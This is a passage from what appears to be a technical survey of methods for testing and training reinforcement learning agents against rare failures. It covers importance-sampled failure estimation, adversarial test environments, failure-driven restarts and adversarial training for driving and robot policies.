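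They also used the estimates to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved during training. After random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so a tester could not rank them. The version chosen using the predictor-based estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random tests. Reliability rose and fell during training, and the last version was not the safest, as one would expect if most training batches contain no failures to correct the policy.

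Uesato and colleagues suggest adding the discovered failures to the agent's training but did not do so. Before the evaluation, they had trained the driving agent on tracks with sharper turns, which reduced its failure rate about 20-fold. They chose these tracks by hand, so the result supports training on harder conditions but does not show that training on failures found with the predictor would work as well.

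### When old failures are out of date

The predictor relies on strong and weak agents failing in related ways. In the simplest case, the probability of failure is g(x) · h(θ), where g(x) is the difficulty of the condition and h(θ) is the weakness of the agent. An earlier agent that fails 100 times as often then provides 100 times as many failures to learn g from. The predictor can be wrong about h, because that error multiplies every prediction for a given agent by the same number, which changes neither their order nor the proposal distribution.

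If the finished agent instead fails in conditions where its earlier versions were safe, the search focuses on the wrong conditions. With a limited number of tests, the risk estimate will also usually be too low, because the sampler rarely draws the dangerous conditions and gives them large weights when it does. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient in this case.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, checked how well old failures carry over by running finished agents again in thousands of conditions from their training logs. Only 2–10% of the results changed, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because almost all the original results were passes. Their counts imply a much larger change among the failures:

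| Task | Old failures that the finished agent passed | Finished agent's failures that were passes in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | about 60% | about 30% |
| Humanoid walking | about 59% | about 57% |
| Driving | about 38% | about 44% |

Chance differences between runs may explain some of these changes, but a tester who only replays old failures will miss a large part of the new ones. Uesato and colleagues tried this, and it found no failures for one humanoid agent. *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (2022) also reports that well-trained agents generally pass these tests.

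The general pattern of difficulty lasts longer than the individual failures. In the parking task, a predictor like Indago's had an average precision of 0.061 on the finished agent's results, compared with 0.014 for a random ranking. Xu, Wang and colleagues' method, DreamTest, scored 0.120. It learns from the log how whole episodes unfold, then generates several possible episodes for each new condition and averages their predicted outcomes.

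They then gave each method 50 tests and counted only failures in conditions not already logged as failures. The best version of DreamTest found an average of 14.5 in parking, 21.5 in humanoid walking and 12.2 in driving. The best versions of the other predictors found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8. The difference for the humanoid was not statistically significant.

### Controlling the danger at every step

A sampler that sets only the starting condition cannot control later events, such as another driver's sudden turn. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents accelerated policy evaluation (APE), which treats these events as the actions of an adversary that learns to make a fixed policy fail.

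Let v(s) be the natural probability that an episode in state s will end in failure. The ideal adversary multiplies the natural probability of each next state s′ by v(s′)/v(s), so it favors next states from which failure is more likely.

For example, suppose another car brakes hard with probability 0.01. The probability of a crash is 0.1 if it does and 0.0001 if it doesn't, so the total crash probability is 0.001099. The ideal adversary makes the car brake hard in 91% of episodes and causes a crash in every episode. The importance weight is (0.01/0.91) × 0.1 with hard braking and (0.99/0.09) × 0.0001 without it. Apart from rounding, both equal the crash probability, 0.0011.

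This works for episodes of any length. The weight for each step is v(s)/v(s′), so the intermediate values cancel in the product of the weights. Since v is 1 once the policy has failed, only v at the starting state remains, which is the failure rate. The ideal adversary therefore avoids the enormous variation in weights that usually makes importance sampling fail on long episodes, and a single episode would be enough to calculate the failure rate exactly.

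The tester doesn't know v in advance, since it is the quantity being estimated, so APE starts with a rough guess. It updates v after each step by weighted temporal-difference learning, then uses the new v to improve the adversary. Xu, Huang and colleagues proved that v and the adversary both converge to the correct answer when the number of states and actions is finite. For larger problems, they use statistical models to approximate both.

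In one test, a car turned left across the path of another, with a natural crash probability of 1.7 in a million. APE's estimate settled after about 1,000 episodes, whereas random testing would need 1.76 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. But APE's estimates averaged 2.8 in a million over five runs, with a standard deviation of 2.9 in a million, so they were only a rough guide to the true rate. APE also had to start with a wider than natural range of behaviour for the other car to produce any crashes.

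Xu, Huang and colleagues compared APE with a version of the cross-entropy method, which CeSoR also uses to refit its sampler. In two versions of the intersection, the cross-entropy sampler caused crashes even more often than APE, but it estimated a crash rate close to zero. The true rate in the easier version was 6.3%. They suspect that the sampler concentrated on a few kinds of crash and missed the others.

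Corso and colleagues demonstrated this problem with an inverted pendulum, which a controller must keep upright against random pushes. It falls about twice in 100,000 episodes, to the left or right. Their method, policy-gradient adaptive importance sampling, extends the cross-entropy method to an adversary, a neural network that chooses each push based on the pendulum's current state.

Over 50,000 episodes, a single adversary usually learned to push the pendulum over in only one direction, and its estimate was about half the true failure rate. Ten repetitions gave almost the same wrong answer, so agreement between runs didn't show that the estimate was accurate. With two adversaries, each specialised in one direction, and the average error fell to 10%, compared with 103% for random testing. In early experiments, the method failed when the adversary had to control many variables at once.

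### Spending a test budget on the worst outcomes

A failure rate counts every failure equally, while CVaR also reflects how bad the failures are. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate a fixed policy's CVaR with a limited number of tests. It assumes the tester can start the simulator from any state and action and sample what happens next.

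For each state–action pair g, their method calculates an influence σ_g, which measures how much the outcome of one sample typically changes the CVaR estimate. If the tester takes n_g samples of each pair, the squared error of the estimate is approximately

Σ σ_g² / n_g.

For a fixed total number of samples, the squared error is smallest when n_g is proportional to σ_g. With 100 samples and two pairs whose influences are 9 and 1, an even split gives a squared error of 81/50 + 1/50 = 1.64. Taking 90 samples of the first pair and 10 of the second reduces it to 81/90 + 1/10 = 1.

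Because the influences are unknown, the method first estimates them from a small pilot study that samples every pair equally. It then spends the rest of the budget according to those estimates, and only these later samples enter the final estimate. In a slippery grid world with a cliff, its mean squared error was 41% lower than when the researchers allocated samples by how often the policy visited each pair, and 76% lower than when they sampled complete episodes with the same budget.

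A pilot study can also miss a rare but serious outcome, which leads the method to take too few samples where they matter most. In a controlled test, the method's error was about a fifth of equal sampling's error when only one of ten pairs affected CVaR, but four to five times equal sampling's error when all ten mattered equally. Bourigault and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the calculated shares with the policy's visit frequencies. Under their assumptions, the resulting squared error is at most twice that of the ideal allocation when the budget is large.

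For some policies that rarely fail, estimating CVaR is no different from estimating the mean. If the return R equals its maximum, R_max, in more than 1 − α of episodes, the worst fraction α contains every imperfect episode, and

CVaR = (E[R] − (1 − α) · R_max) / α.

For the fast driving policy from the earlier example, the formula gives (8.9 − 0.95 × 10)/0.05 = −12 at α = 5%, as before. Allocating samples by their effect on the tail doesn't help here, but it may when successful episodes have different returns.

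### Testing with a separate sampler

These results are a reason not to test a policy with the sampler that trained it. A policy improves most in the conditions it practises. If the sampler misses some danger, the policy gets little practice with it, and a test with the same sampler will probably miss it too. For example, an adversary that pushes the pendulum only to the left could train a controller to resist those pushes. In a later test, the same adversary would find almost no failures, even if pushes to the right were as dangerous as before training.

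Importance weights offer little protection against failures the sampler misses, because they can correct a failure's frequency only if the sampler draws it. Uesato and colleagues' failure predictor is not fully independent of training, since it learns from the training log.

They suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random estimate if it contains at least several failures. This takes at most twice as many tests as random testing alone. The random tests also put an upper limit on the failure rate that does not depend on the predictor. If 15,000 of them produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 5,000. This limit is much weaker than the guided estimate of around 1 in 110,000 for the humanoid, but it holds even if the finished agent fails in new ways.

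If the designers then train the policy on the failures they found, they need new tests to measure the improvement, because the policy may have learned to handle those particular conditions while still failing in similar ones.

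## What is gained by starting episodes near failure?

When a test uncovers a failure, the simulator can save the complete state from shortly before it and start later training episodes there. In the car-following game, the leader brakes hard in about one episode in 25, so an agent that always starts from the beginning drives for over 750 simulated seconds per hard brake. If the simulator saves the state in which the leader starts to brake, each further attempt may take only five seconds.

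Restarts are most useful in long tasks where a few late decisions determine the outcome. Chen and Xie (2026), in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, trained agents for a card game where winning takes several hundred decisions. In an early measurement, the boss fight at the end of the game's third act accounted for 7% of one agent's decisions and 59% of its losses.

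### What a new starting point does to the goal

A policy gradient weights each state in proportion to how often the policy reaches it. If a dangerous junction lies behind ten choices and an untrained policy gets each one right half the time, only one episode in 1,024 reaches the junction. According to *Exploring Restart Distributions* (Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues, 2018), Kakade and Langford showed in 2002 that, under certain conditions, starting episodes more evenly across the possible states improves learning, even when performance is still measured from the original start.

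The extra starting points don't have to change the goal. A policy that is optimal from the usual start must also act optimally in every state it can reach from there, so practice in those states doesn't conflict with the original task. Tavakoli and colleagues point out that this holds when the program stores a separate value for each state. In a neural network, an update for one state also affects others, and frequent restarts make the network more accurate near the restart states and less accurate elsewhere.

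For example, suppose a car's sensors cannot distinguish a plastic bag from a rock. Braking loses 1 point, hitting a rock loses 50, and one object in 100 is a rock. Driving on loses half a point on average, so it is better than braking. If restarts put a rock in front of the car half the time, driving on appears to lose 25 points on average, and the policy learns to brake for every bag. With sensors that can distinguish the two, the best policy brakes for rocks and drives over bags at either frequency.

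The argument also assumes that the goal is to maximize expected return. Under static CVaR, the best action can depend on the rewards collected so far, so a restarted episode would have to include the rewards collected before its starting state.

Tavakoli and colleagues tested three ways of choosing the states from which to restart episodes: at random from recent states, in proportion to the error in each state's predicted value, and from the agent's most successful episodes. Restarts supplied only 10% of the training data but improved learning on all four simulated control tasks, most on the two that were hardest to explore. None of the three methods specifically selected failures.

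A policy can learn from restarts how to respond to danger, but not necessarily how to avoid it. If every restart in the driving game began with the leader already braking, the car could learn to brake or swerve sooner, but it could not choose the gap it started with. It would need episodes that start earlier to learn what gap to keep. Because better braking makes a small gap less risky, a policy that maximises expected return might even follow more closely after this training.

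### RARE: practising where the policy could do better

Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) choose restarts by testing the policy during training. Their method, described in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, is called RARE. One of their test environments is Racetrack, in which a car has to cross a grid to a goal line without hitting a wall, and its attempts to accelerate or brake sometimes fail. After a warm-up period, RARE repeats a cycle every 10,000 episodes:

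1. The agent trains on episodes that begin either at the usual start or at a state from an archive.
2. The program adds visited states to the archive if the network's value estimate changes unexpectedly there or if the state is unfamiliar.
3. It cuts the archive to a fixed size, 151 states on one of the maps, and keeps states that differ from one another.
4. It runs the current policy repeatedly from every archived state and every usual start to measure how often the car reaches the goal.
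5. It estimates the regret of each state, which is the gap between the best possible result from that state and the policy's current result.
6. It gives states with high regret more influence over the next round of training.

One version of RARE starts more episodes in high-regret states. The other picks archived states at random but replays data from high-regret episodes more often when it updates the network. Both keep some weight on the usual starting states so that the policy does not forget the original task.

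Using regret instead of the failure rate keeps the agent from spending too much time on states where failure is unavoidable. Suppose the best possible policy gets through a narrow passage 40% of the time and the current one 35%, while on an ordinary bend they succeed 95% and 70% of the time. The current policy fails more often in the passage (65% against 30%), but its regret, the gap between it and the best policy, is larger on the bend (25 points against 5). Gros and colleagues built a map with such passages. Without the regret estimate, the agent practised there too often, and its final performance was worse.

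The best possible result is unknown, so RARE estimates it as the best result the policy has achieved so far in nearby states. This estimate is too low for a problem the policy could solve but never has. If the policy has always failed nine times out of ten in some state, the estimated regret there is zero. A minimum sampling weight keeps such states in training, but they no longer get priority.

On one Racetrack map, RARE's car reached the goal with probability 0.74, compared with 0.65 for Go-Explore, which restarts from rarely visited states, and 0.5 for ordinary deep Q-learning, which always starts from the beginning. The methods did about equally well on the easiest map. In a grid world with moving obstacles and a door, Go-Explore and RARE both reached the goal, RARE more often, but deep Q-learning never did. These averages exclude training runs in which the agent never reached the goal,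 so they are little evidence of how reliably each method learns.

RARE's evaluations may also have required a lot of simulation. Gros and colleagues wanted each measured probability to be within 0.05 of the truth with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, guarantees this with about 740 runs per state. Evaluating 151 states once would then take about 110,000 runs, more than the 100,000 episodes used for training. More efficient tests may need fewer runs, but methods trained for the same number of episodes can still use different amounts of simulation.

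### Failure-driven restarts in Slay the Spire 2

In Slay the Spire 2, a player goes through three acts of fights, shops and other events while building a deck of cards, and a single defeat ends the run. Chen and Xie ran the game's own code, which reproduces a run exactly from its random seed and the player's actions. Their program can therefore store a situation as a seed and a list of actions, then replay the list to return to it. It checks that the replay reached the right situation by comparing what the agent would observe with a stored fingerprint. The replayed actions use simulator time, but the policy does not learn from them.

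Half of all training episodes restart from stored states, when suitable ones are available. The program sorts these states into 12 situations: the start of each act, and the start of a monster, elite or boss fight in each act. It chooses among the situations based on where the agent loses full games. A loss in a fight adds 0.65 to that fight's score and 0.35 to the score of the act's start, because a poor deck may have contributed. A loss outside a fight adds 1 to the score of the act's start. The scores halve at each update, so old losses gradually stop counting, and a small constant keeps every situation in use.

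Each situation has several stored states, and the program favours those whose outcome is uncertain. If the agent has lost ℓ of n restarts from a state, its estimated chance of losing is q = (ℓ + 1)/(n + 2), and the state gets the weight

0.1 + 4q(1 − q).

A new state has q = 0.5 and a weight of 1.1. After ten losses in ten attempts, the weight falls to about 0.4.

To isolate the effect of choosing restarts by losses, Chen and Xie compared this method with choosing evenly among the 12 situations and with never restarting. They trained agents for two of the game's characters, Regent and Silent, at the lowest difficulty. For each character, they started each method from the same three randomly initialized networks, which made 18 runs of about 50 million decisions each. The table gives the number of wins in 1,024 new games played from the ordinary start.

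| Character and initial network | No restarts | Even choice | Choice by losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regent 1 | 74 | 54 | 99 |
| Regent 2 | 60 | 54 | 94 |
| Regent 3 | 80 | 106 | 131 |
| Silent 1 | 114 | 72 | 86 |
| Silent 2 | 28 | 53 | 40 |
| Silent 3 | 29 | 35 | 46 |

For Regent, choosing restart points by losses raised the average win rate from 7.0% to 10.5%. Choosing them evenly did no better on average than using no restarts, so the benefit came from where the restarts began. For Silent, all three methods averaged between 5.2% and 5.6%, and the initial network mattered far more than the method.

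The Regent result is encouraging but rests on only three comparisons. If the choice of restarts made no difference, choosing by losses would still come out ahead in all three one time in eight. The restarts also required extra simulation. Choosing by losses meant replaying about 45% as many decisions as the agent made itself, slightly fewer than the even choice required.

### Why loss counts can send practice to the wrong place

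Chen and Xie give a counterexample to their own rule. An agent must pass both stages of a task. It passes the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.5, so its overall success rate is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Of all attempts, 40% fail in the first stage and 30% fail in the second (half of the 60% that reach it). The rule therefore assigns more practice to the first stage.

But the same improvement raises overall success more in the second stage. If the probability of passing the first stage rises by 0.1, overall success becomes 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. If the probability of passing the second rises by 0.1, overall success becomes 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In general, improving one stage raises overall success by the improvement times the probability of passing the other stage, which is 0.5 when the first stage improves and 0.6 when the second does.

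The first stage has more losses only because every attempt goes through it. Dividing each stage's losses by the number of attempts that reach it identifies the right stage, with failure rates of 40% for the first and 50% for the second. But this correction assumes that equal practice produces equal improvement everywhere, which isn't true of RARE's narrow passages, for example.

Results from the game's highest difficulty, where a run ends with two bosses in a row, show the same problem. An agent playing the character Ironclad reached the first boss in 63% of games, beat it in 64% of those, and then beat the second in 32% of the remaining games. Raising the success rate against the second boss by five percentage points would win about two more games in 100, while the same improvement in either earlier stage would win about one. Chen and Xie therefore had good reason to try extra practice against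 the second boss, with repeated fights and an additional reward for each one. Ironclad won 141 of 1,024 games with this practice, hardly more than the 138 it won with ordinary further training, and Regent won 102 instead of 138.

Many losses to the final bosses may have been decided long before the fight. Chen and Xie took 125 of these losses and had the agent replay the whole third act 12 times for each. In 90 cases (72%), it never won. They conclude that the decisive mistakes came earlier, in building the deck. However, 12 losses in a row do not prove that a position is hopeless, since an agent with a 10% chance of winning each replay would lose all 12 about 28% of the time.

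A stronger player could also do somewhat better from the same positions. The agent won 112 of 421 games that it had brought to the first final boss. When Spire Mentor, a program that searches through possible moves, took over at that boss in the same games, it won 138. Some of the agent's remaining losses therefore came from poor play in the fights, which practice against the second boss did not correct.

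### Learning only from critical moments

Restarts give the agent more critical moments to learn from. Dense reinforcement learning instead removes the uninformative moments from the data. Feng, Sun and colleagues introduced it in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). The method applies the idea behind the curse of rarity, that uneventful data mostly add noise, to individual states within an episode.

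A state is uncritical if every available action leads to the same expected return. Such a state contributes nothing to the policy gradient on average. If v is the common value of all actions in state s, its average contribution is

Σ π(a|s) · v · ∇ log π(a|s) = v · Σ ∇π(a|s) = v · ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over the actions a. The last step uses the fact that the action probabilities always add up to 1. Removing the state leaves the average gradient unchanged and eliminates the noise that the state adds in a finite batch.

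Feng and colleagues proved that if critical states make up a fraction ρ of all states, the variance of the gradient estimate falls to at most ρ times its original value. The bound requires the same assumption as Liu and Feng's earlier result.

The method then connects each critical state directly to the next. In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in front of the self-driving car and forced it to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle changed lanes and hit it. At ten simulation steps per second, 28 uncritical steps lay between the two manoeuvres. Once the program removes them, information about the crash can pass from the second manoeuvre to the first without going through 28 value estimates that may be little better than random.

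In practice, the program has to estimate which states are critical. Feng and colleagues estimated whether a crash was possible within a short time, such as one second. The proof still applies if this estimate includes some noncritical states, but not if it misses critical ones. A one-second limit could miss a gradual mistake, such as letting the distance to the car ahead shrink over half a minute.

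**The *Nature* study trained the traffic around the self-driving car rather than the car itself.** In a first experiment, a neural network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the car and received a reward of 20 whenever the car crashed. Dense learning discarded 80.5% of the episodes entirely and 99.3% of all steps. By the theorem, this reduces the variance by a factor of about 140. The network learned to cause crashes, whereas the same algorithm made no progress when trained on all the data.

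The goal of the main experiment was to measure the car's crash rate with fewer tests. At each moment, the network set the probability that one nearby vehicle would make a dangerous manoeuvre. In two-lane highway traffic, this raised the share of tests that ended in a crash from 1.58 in 10 million to 3.2 in 1,000. Importance weights corrected the estimated crash rate for this increase. Estimating the rate to within about 30% took about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million.

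Feng and colleagues also tested a real Lincoln car on two tracks, where it reacted to simulated vehicles around it. Reaching the same precision took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million under natural conditions. These gains, around 100,000-fold, are the largest in the study. However, the track tests used simpler traffic models than the main simulations.

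They suggest that the near misses from these tests could also speed up the car's training, but leave that for future study. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) combined dense learning with restarts by starting each episode in a randomly chosen critical state. Their work also concerns testing, not training.

Dense learning is harder to apply to the driver, which also has to learn from uneventful driving, so other researchers give the driver more difficult scenarios. *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms* (2022) proposes repeatedly searching for rare failures, adding the dangerous scenarios to a library and training the driver on them. Niu, Xu and colleagues (2023) use a similar cycle in *Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop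 Individualized Curricula*. They evaluate the driver, select scenarios that are difficult for it from an existing library and train it on those. They report that it handled risky scenarios much better than drivers trained with other curricula and remained competent in simpler ones.

*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) also trains the driver, against an adversary that disturbs the driver's observations. The adversary concentrates on causing safety-critical failures, while the driver learns to balance safety and efficiency. These projects and the University of Michigan's later announcement about near misses show that a driver can be trained on rare dangers. The speed-ups in the *Nature* study, however, measure how much faster a tester can estimate a crash rate, and none of this work supports applying them to the driver's training.

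### Starting states from which recovery is impossible

If a car is already sliding towards a wall and no action can stop it, the agent has nothing to learn from restarting there. The state is very dangerous, but it is uncritical by the definition above because every action ends in the same crash. Episodes that start there add noise to the gradient without changing its average. If the reward counts how long the agent lasts, they can still affect the policy, but only by teaching it to delay the crash.

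In *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning*, Duburcq, Schramm and colleagues (2022) trained a walking exoskeleton to keep its balance after a push. Ideally, training would start from every state from which the exoskeleton could still recover. But nobody knows which states these are, because they depend on the best possible policy, and many states chosen at random would be beyond recovery. The researchers therefore started from points along standing and walking motions that a conventional planner had generated, and added random variation. These starts are close to balanced, so most of the danger came from the simulated pushes that followed.

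Another approach is to check whether a capable controller can recover. *SimPT* (2026) applies it to robots that follow written instructions. When a robot fails a task, the simulator restores a saved state from the latest stage the robot reached, and a motion planner tries to finish the task. If the planner fails, it tries again from an earlier stage, and if necessary from the beginning. The planner's successful attempts become training data for the robot's policy. A reinforcement learning system could use the same check to decide where to restart, although the check would wrongly exclude states from which the policy could recover but the planner couldn't.

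Chen and Xie's weights and RARE's regret estimate do not need a separate controller. Both reduce practice in states where the agent keeps failing, but neither shows whether failure there is unavoidable or the agent has not yet learned to handle the state. When the cause is unclear, moving the restart point earlier is safer because it gives the agent a chance to avoid the dangerous state. However, each attempt then takes longer, and fewer attempts reach the critical moment.

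Starting states that a designer invents can also differ from those the policy gets into. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a recovery controller for simulated robots practised from randomised postures that resembled falls, but these excluded some face-down positions that could occur in use. Restarting from the policy's own failures avoids this mismatch, although the collected states need updating as the policy changes.

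A higher success rate from restarts does not by itself show that the policy has improved at the original task. *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, measures recovery and ordinary performance separately. It restarts each policy from the midpoint of recorded failures that were not used in training and counts how often the policy recovers. It also runs the policy from normal starts and compares its success rate with the original policy's to check whether recovery training has made ordinary performance worse.

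## What happens when an opponent is trained to create the danger?

Restarts return the agent to dangers that earlier episodes produced. A trained opponent, or adversary, can create new dangers and change them as the policy improves. Corso and colleagues trained an adversary to push over a pendulum so they could estimate the failure rate of its fixed controller. In adversarial training the controller learns too, so the two keep adapting to each other.

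### A game between two learners

Most of this work goes back to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017). Policies trained in a simulator often fail on real robots because friction, masses and other details differ. In engineering, H-infinity control designs controllers for the worst disturbance within set limits. Pinto and colleagues borrowed this idea and treated the differences between simulator and robot as extra forces on the robot. An adversary that learns to apply damaging forces in the simulator can prepare the policy for many of these differences at once.

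At each step t, the policy π chooses an action a and the adversary ν chooses an action b, such as a push. Both actions affect the next state. The policy receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The goal of training is

max over π of min over ν of E[ Σ γ^t · r(s_t, a_t, b_t) ],

where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count less. The inner minimum finds the most damaging adversary for a given policy. The outer maximum then picks the policy that does best against its own worst adversary.

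Solving this exactly is impractical for neural networks, so training alternates between the two sides:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and train the policy to raise its return.
2. Hold the policy fixed and train the adversary to lower that return.
3. Repeat with the updated pair.

Pinto and colleagues tested this on an inverted pendulum and four simulated robots. They report that it made training more stable and the policies more robust to changed test conditions. The policies outperformed the baseline even when no adversary was present.

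An adversary makes danger more frequent during training, and because nothing corrects for the extra danger, it also changes what the policy maximises. As with CVaR, the policy trains for a limited worst case, but the designer sets the limit by choosing what the adversary controls and how strongly.

Ideally, the alternating loop ends at an equilibrium, where neither side can improve by changing alone. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) describes it as the solution of this max-min problem. But the loop can also cycle. If the adversary always pushes a pendulum to the left, the policy learns to resist leftward pushes. The adversary then switches to the right, and as the policy adapts, it may forget how to resist leftward pushes.

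*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) changes the learning rule so that one side accounts for the other's response. It also adapts how much it restrains the adversary during training, so the policy faces gradually harder conditions. The method outperformed both robust and ordinary baselines on two tasks.

### A cautious driver against a risk-seeking adversary

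An adversary can lower the expected return through many small losses without causing a disaster. Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) wanted an adversary that looked for crashes. In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a driving policy on a racetrack in the TORCS simulator. The policy and the adversary took turns controlling the same car, with the policy acting for ten steps and then the adversary for one.

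A single bad action rarely crashes a car, so the adversary has to steer towards the wall repeatedly. Random interference seldom does this. If a third of random actions steer to the right, five interventions in a row will all steer that way only once in 243 attempts on average.

Pan and colleagues measured risk with an ensemble of ten value estimates. The ten networks shared their early layers but learned from different random samples of the data. For each action, the policy and the adversary used the scores

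policy: Q_P(s, a) − λ · Var[Q_P(s, a)]

adversary: Q_A(s, a) + λ · Var[Q_A(s, a)],

where Q_P estimates the return, Q_A estimates its negative, and the variance is taken across the ten networks. The policy was therefore risk-averse and the adversary risk-seeking. With λ = 0.1, the value they used, an action with an estimated return of 1.0 and a variance of 4 gets a score of 0.6 from the policy. The policy would prefer an action with a return of 0.8 and a variance of 0.5, which scores 0.75.

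This variance measures how much the networks disagree, which is usually greatest in unfamiliar situations, whereas a mean-variance objective uses the variance of returns. If an action led to a crash half the time, all ten networks could eventually learn the same average value, and the variance would fall towards zero although the danger remained. The finished policy chooses actions by the average of the ten estimates. Taken literally, this means the variance affects only which actions the policy tries during training, and any caution in the finished driver has to come from the heavy crash penalty.

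That penalty was 2.5 points, and ordinary driving earned small rewards for speed along the road. The table shows the average crash-related reward per episode, where zero is best.

| Training | No interference | Random interference | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, no interference | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ensemble, no interference | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ensemble, random interference | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
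| Ensemble, random interference, variance penalty | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ensemble, adversary without variance terms | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ensemble, adversary with variance terms on both sides | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The variance penalty hardly helped a policy trained on random interference when it faced the trained adversary, but it made a large difference when the policy had also trained against an adversary. In undisturbed driving, however, training against an adversary without variance terms gave a worse result than training on random interference.

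Pan and colleagues conclude that their method leads to substantially fewer crashes, but we can't work out the number of crashes from these scores because an episode can incur the penalty more than once, as the averages below −2.5 show. The scores also average each model's best results and come from a single track, so they are better evidence for the ranking than for the size of the improvement.

### Why an unlimited adversary teaches little

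Pan and colleagues' adversary controlled only one step in eleven. Without some such limit, adversarial training can stop being useful. If the adversary can force the same crash whatever the policy does, the inner minimum is the same for every policy, so the outer maximization cannot distinguish between them.

The policy may also learn to avoid crashes by not doing its task. Suppose completing a trip earns 10 points, crashing loses 100 and staying parked earns nothing. If the adversary can hit any moving car, the best policy is to stay parked. A lower crash rate is therefore weak evidence of a better policy unless the policy still completes its trips.

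An adversary that a skilled policy could handle may be too strong for one that has just started training. When Pan and colleagues introduced their adversary from the start of training, the policy could not earn any reward, so they let the policy drive without the adversary for the first 550,000 steps.

An opponent's attacks can also be unrealistic. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) describe generated vehicles that spin in place or make impossible turns to hit the driver. They warn that extremely unlikely behaviour can make a policy overly cautious, even when that behaviour is physically possible. For example, a car might never overtake if it expects every nearby vehicle to swerve into it.

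### Keeping the traffic realistic

One way to limit the adversary is to start from recorded traffic. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2023) did this in *CAT* (closed-loop adversarial training). Their program takes a normal scene from a driving log and changes another vehicle's path to make the scene dangerous for the current policy. After the policy trains on these scenes, the program creates new ones for the updated policy.

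CAT uses motion prediction models to generate possible paths and estimate their probabilities. It then favours paths that are both plausible and likely to cause a collision. For example, suppose another car has three possible paths:

| Path | Natural probability | Chance of a collision | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Drifts towards the driver | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
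| Cuts in sharply | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.012 |

The sharp cut-in has the highest product, although it is the least common path. Zhang and colleagues tested CAT in the MetaDrive simulator on hundreds of scenes from real driving data. They report that it made driving policies safer in both the original and the dangerous versions of held-out scenes.

Multiplying by a natural probability does not guarantee a realistic result, because a high enough chance of a collision can outweigh a very low natural probability. Nie and colleagues tested CAT and their own generator, SAGE, against a car that repeated its recorded path. CAT caused a collision in 95% of scenes and SAGE, at its most aggressive setting, in 76%. But CAT's penalty for unrealistic behaviour was 8.9, compared with 1.4 for SAGE, and its penalty for crossing road lines was 9.1, compared with 1.1.

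During training, SAGE ranks any path that obeys the road map above any path that violates it, however effective the illegal path is as an attack. Among legal paths, it trades off aggression against realism. When Nie and colleagues removed the map rule, the generator learned to take shortcuts off the road. A weighted penalty worked better than no rule but not as well as the strict ranking.

The designer can also adjust SAGE's aggression without retraining it. Nie and colleagues trained one generator that mainly favours attacks and another that mainly favours realism, both from the same original network. They then mixed their parameters:

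θ = (1 − λ) · θ_realistic + λ · θ_aggressive.

The traffic becomes gradually more aggressive as λ increases. With the aggression preference set to 0, SAGE's traffic hit the recorded car in 16% of scenes, and at 0.5 it did so in 50%. During driver training, Nie and colleagues increased both the aggression and the share of adversarial scenes over time so that the driver kept its ordinary skills.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, which keeps the adversary close to normal traffic but changes what it attacks. CAT looks for collisions, whereas ADV-0 looks for anything that lowers the driver's return, including leaving the road or stalling at a junction. For a policy π, its ideal adversary chooses a path Y with probability

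P(Y) ∝ P_normal(Y) · exp(−J(π, Y)/τ),

where J is the driver's expected return against that path. A path that lowers J by an additional τ gets about 2.7 times as much weight. A small τ concentrates on the worst attacks, while a large one leaves the traffic close to normal.

Running the driver against every candidate path would take a lot of computation, so ADV-0 estimates the return from geometry alone, by comparing each path with the driver's recent paths. Preference learning then updates the traffic generator to make the more damaging path in each pair more probable, with a penalty for moving too far from normal traffic. The driver trains against paths from the updated generator, and the cycle repeats.

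In tests, the most aggressive setting of τ produced worse drivers than τ = 0.1, probably because its attacks overwhelmed them early in training. At τ = 5, the attacks were too weak to expose the drivers' weaknesses consistently.

ADV-0 also comes with a mathematical lower bound on performance in real traffic, but the bound is too loose to be reassuring. It subtracts

(√2 · γ · V_max/(1 − γ)) · √D

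from the return against the adversary, where V_max is the largest possible value and D is the average divergence between adversarial and normal traffic. With γ = 0.99, the subtracted amount exceeds V_max unless D is below about 0.00005. The case for ADV-0 therefore rests on its experiments.

### Crashes and completed routes

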